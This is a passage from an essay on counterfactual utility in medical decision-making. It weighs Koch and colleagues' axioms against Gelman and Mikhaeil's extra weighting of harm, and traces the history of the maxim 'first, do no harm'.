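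The tuberculosis circle disappears in the same way. Taking strong antibiotics when the alternative was no treatment is a different option from taking them when the alternative was weak antibiotics. The hospital's three decisions then involve six options instead of three, and the six can be ranked consistently.

Almost any pattern of choices looks consistent if we describe the options finely enough, so this defence works only if the added detail is something a reasonable person could care about. Koch and colleagues trace the disagreement to one axiom. Ordinary utility follows from the same axioms plus this one, under which a person is indifferent between two situations with the same action, the same recorded facts and the same chances of each actual outcome. Treatment 1 before and after the shift in its effects is such a pair, because its harm rate changes but its survival rate doesn't. Someone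 who cares which of the two situations patients are in rejects the extra axiom but isn't being inconsistent, even though no survival data could show which situation is real.

### The price of coherence

People eventually have to choose between treatments alone, so Koch and colleagues study two ways to derive those choices from the fuller preferences, which also take each treatment's alternatives into account. One method considers only the options currently available. The hospital uses it when comparing treatments in pairs, and it can produce circular preferences. Koch and colleagues report that this method is guaranteed to avoid such cycles only if the utility in effect ignores the coupling, which rules out any extra weight on killing.

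The other method fixes the full list of options and the coupling in advance and gives every option one score. This never leads to circular preferences, but the choice between two drugs can depend on a third that the doctor isn't considering. In one example, drug A always works and drug B works half the time. Choosing A scores a point if drug C would have failed, and choosing B scores a point if B works. If C works for 25% of patients, A averages 0.75 points and B averages 0.5. If C improves and works for 75%, A averages only 0.25, so the doctor should switch to B, although neither A nor B has changed. The scoring rule is deliberately artificial, but the axioms allow it.

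Koch and colleagues also criticise the use of stochastic potential outcomes. A score for living and dying doesn't determine a score for a 5/6 chance of living, which can be defined in many ways. Gelman and Mikhaeil's definition favours the seven-chamber gun. Another, which agrees with theirs whenever survival is certain or impossible, multiplies the chances together and gives −1/21 again. Koch and colleagues prove that, with two options and under mild conditions, any rule of this kind recommends the same action as some rule that ignores counterfactuals. Gelman and Mikhaeil could answer that they want this result for the guns, and that the extra weight on harm still matters when a treatment helps one kind of patient and harms another.

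Koch and colleagues think the verdict on the guns seems absurd only because of the setting. They apply the same numbers to a judge who can release arrestees or demand cash bail. Five-sixths of those released would avoid rearrest, compared with six-sevenths of those given bail. If each person's outcomes under the two decisions are independent, bail prevents 6 rearrests among every 42 people and causes 5. A judge who worries more about harm done by the state than about crimes it fails to prevent might reasonably choose release.

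The judge's choice does seem reasonable, but an ordinary utility can explain it. Bail is itself a burden because it costs money and can put people in jail. Koch and colleagues mention that an ordinary utility with a penalty for acting can also favour the first option. Here the penalty need only exceed 1/42, or about 2.4%, of the value of preventing a rearrest. The example would support the extra weight on harm more strongly if bail imposed no burden, and it would then be much more like the choice between guns.

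There is better evidence that people do care about what might have been. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. No ordinary utility of money fits both choices, because the second pair is the first with every chance divided by four. A counterfactual utility that includes regret at missing the better prize can fit them. This explains how people choose, but it doesn't show that they should choose this way.

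Koch and colleagues concede that researchers can usually calculate an expected counterfactual utility from data only if it is additive, and an additive utility can't give extra weight to killing. They also don't argue that anyone should give killing extra weight. They think that choice belongs to the decision-maker, and that a statistician's job is to find the best decision given the choice. With their axioms, they therefore answer the charge that such preferences are incoherent, but they leave open whether a hospital should impose the extra weight on its patients.

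### What has "first, do no harm" meant in medicine?

People who weigh harm more heavily than failure to help often appeal to the maxim "do no harm". Ben-Michael and colleagues, for example, attribute it to the Hippocratic Oath and read it as a reason to count an error of commission as worse than an error of omission. In *The Application Matters*, a post on Gelman's blog, Mikhaeil (2026) examines whether the history supports these claims.

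The phrase "first, do no harm" does not appear in the Oath or in the other writings associated with Hippocrates. Mikhaeil relies on a 2005 history by Cedric Smith, who traced it to the seventeenth-century English physician Thomas Sydenham. The maxim came with no wider theory to explain it. The American physician Louis Lasagna pointed out that a doctor who followed it literally would have to deny important treatment to everyone, since only inert remedies are sure to do no harm. He thought doctors should balance possible gains against possible harms, and wished for better measurements of the probabilities. People who weigh harm more heavily than failure to help don't take the maxim literally either, but they then have no source for how much weight harm should get.

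A similar line does appear in *Epidemics I*, one of the Hippocratic texts, which tells physicians "to help, or at least to do no harm". The passage then calls the physician a servant of the art of medicine. Mikhaeil takes it to be about doctors' character and their duties to the patient they are treating. He cites the ethicist Lynn Jansen, who reads the second half of the line as a professional limit. On her reading, doctors should try to improve a patient's life as a whole but refuse to damage the patient's health to do so. A doctor might break this rule by performing a harmful operation to make the patient happier. The rule doesn't help a doctor choose between two drugs that are both meant to keep the patient alive.

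Mikhaeil quotes an 1835 report on gallstone operations in which a committee of mathematicians, including Siméon Denis Poisson, wrote that the statistician must "lose sight of the man taken in isolation". Weighting the harm rate is statistical reasoning in this sense, because it trades deaths in one part of a population against deaths in another. Beckers and colleagues observe that the dispute over harm in medicine has been almost entirely about single patients, although health policy usually concerns groups.

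Newer oaths do include duties to society. Mikhaeil cites oaths from medical schools at Cornell, Pittsburgh and Harvard that commit doctors to justice or fairer access to care. He wants statisticians to work on those problems and to give patients better estimates of risks and benefits, leaving the final choice to patient and doctor.

Mikhaeil's history undermines the claim that medicine has always endorsed a particular trade-off, but it doesn't show that giving harm extra weight is wrong. The phrase "or at least" does suggest that avoiding harm is the minimum a doctor owes, and some patients may see their own treatment that way. A patient who would rather risk dying of the disease than of the drug can ask the doctor to respect that preference, while another with the same illness can ask for whatever gives the best chance of survival. A hospital that built a single weight into a policy for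 both patients would need a justification beyond the maxim.
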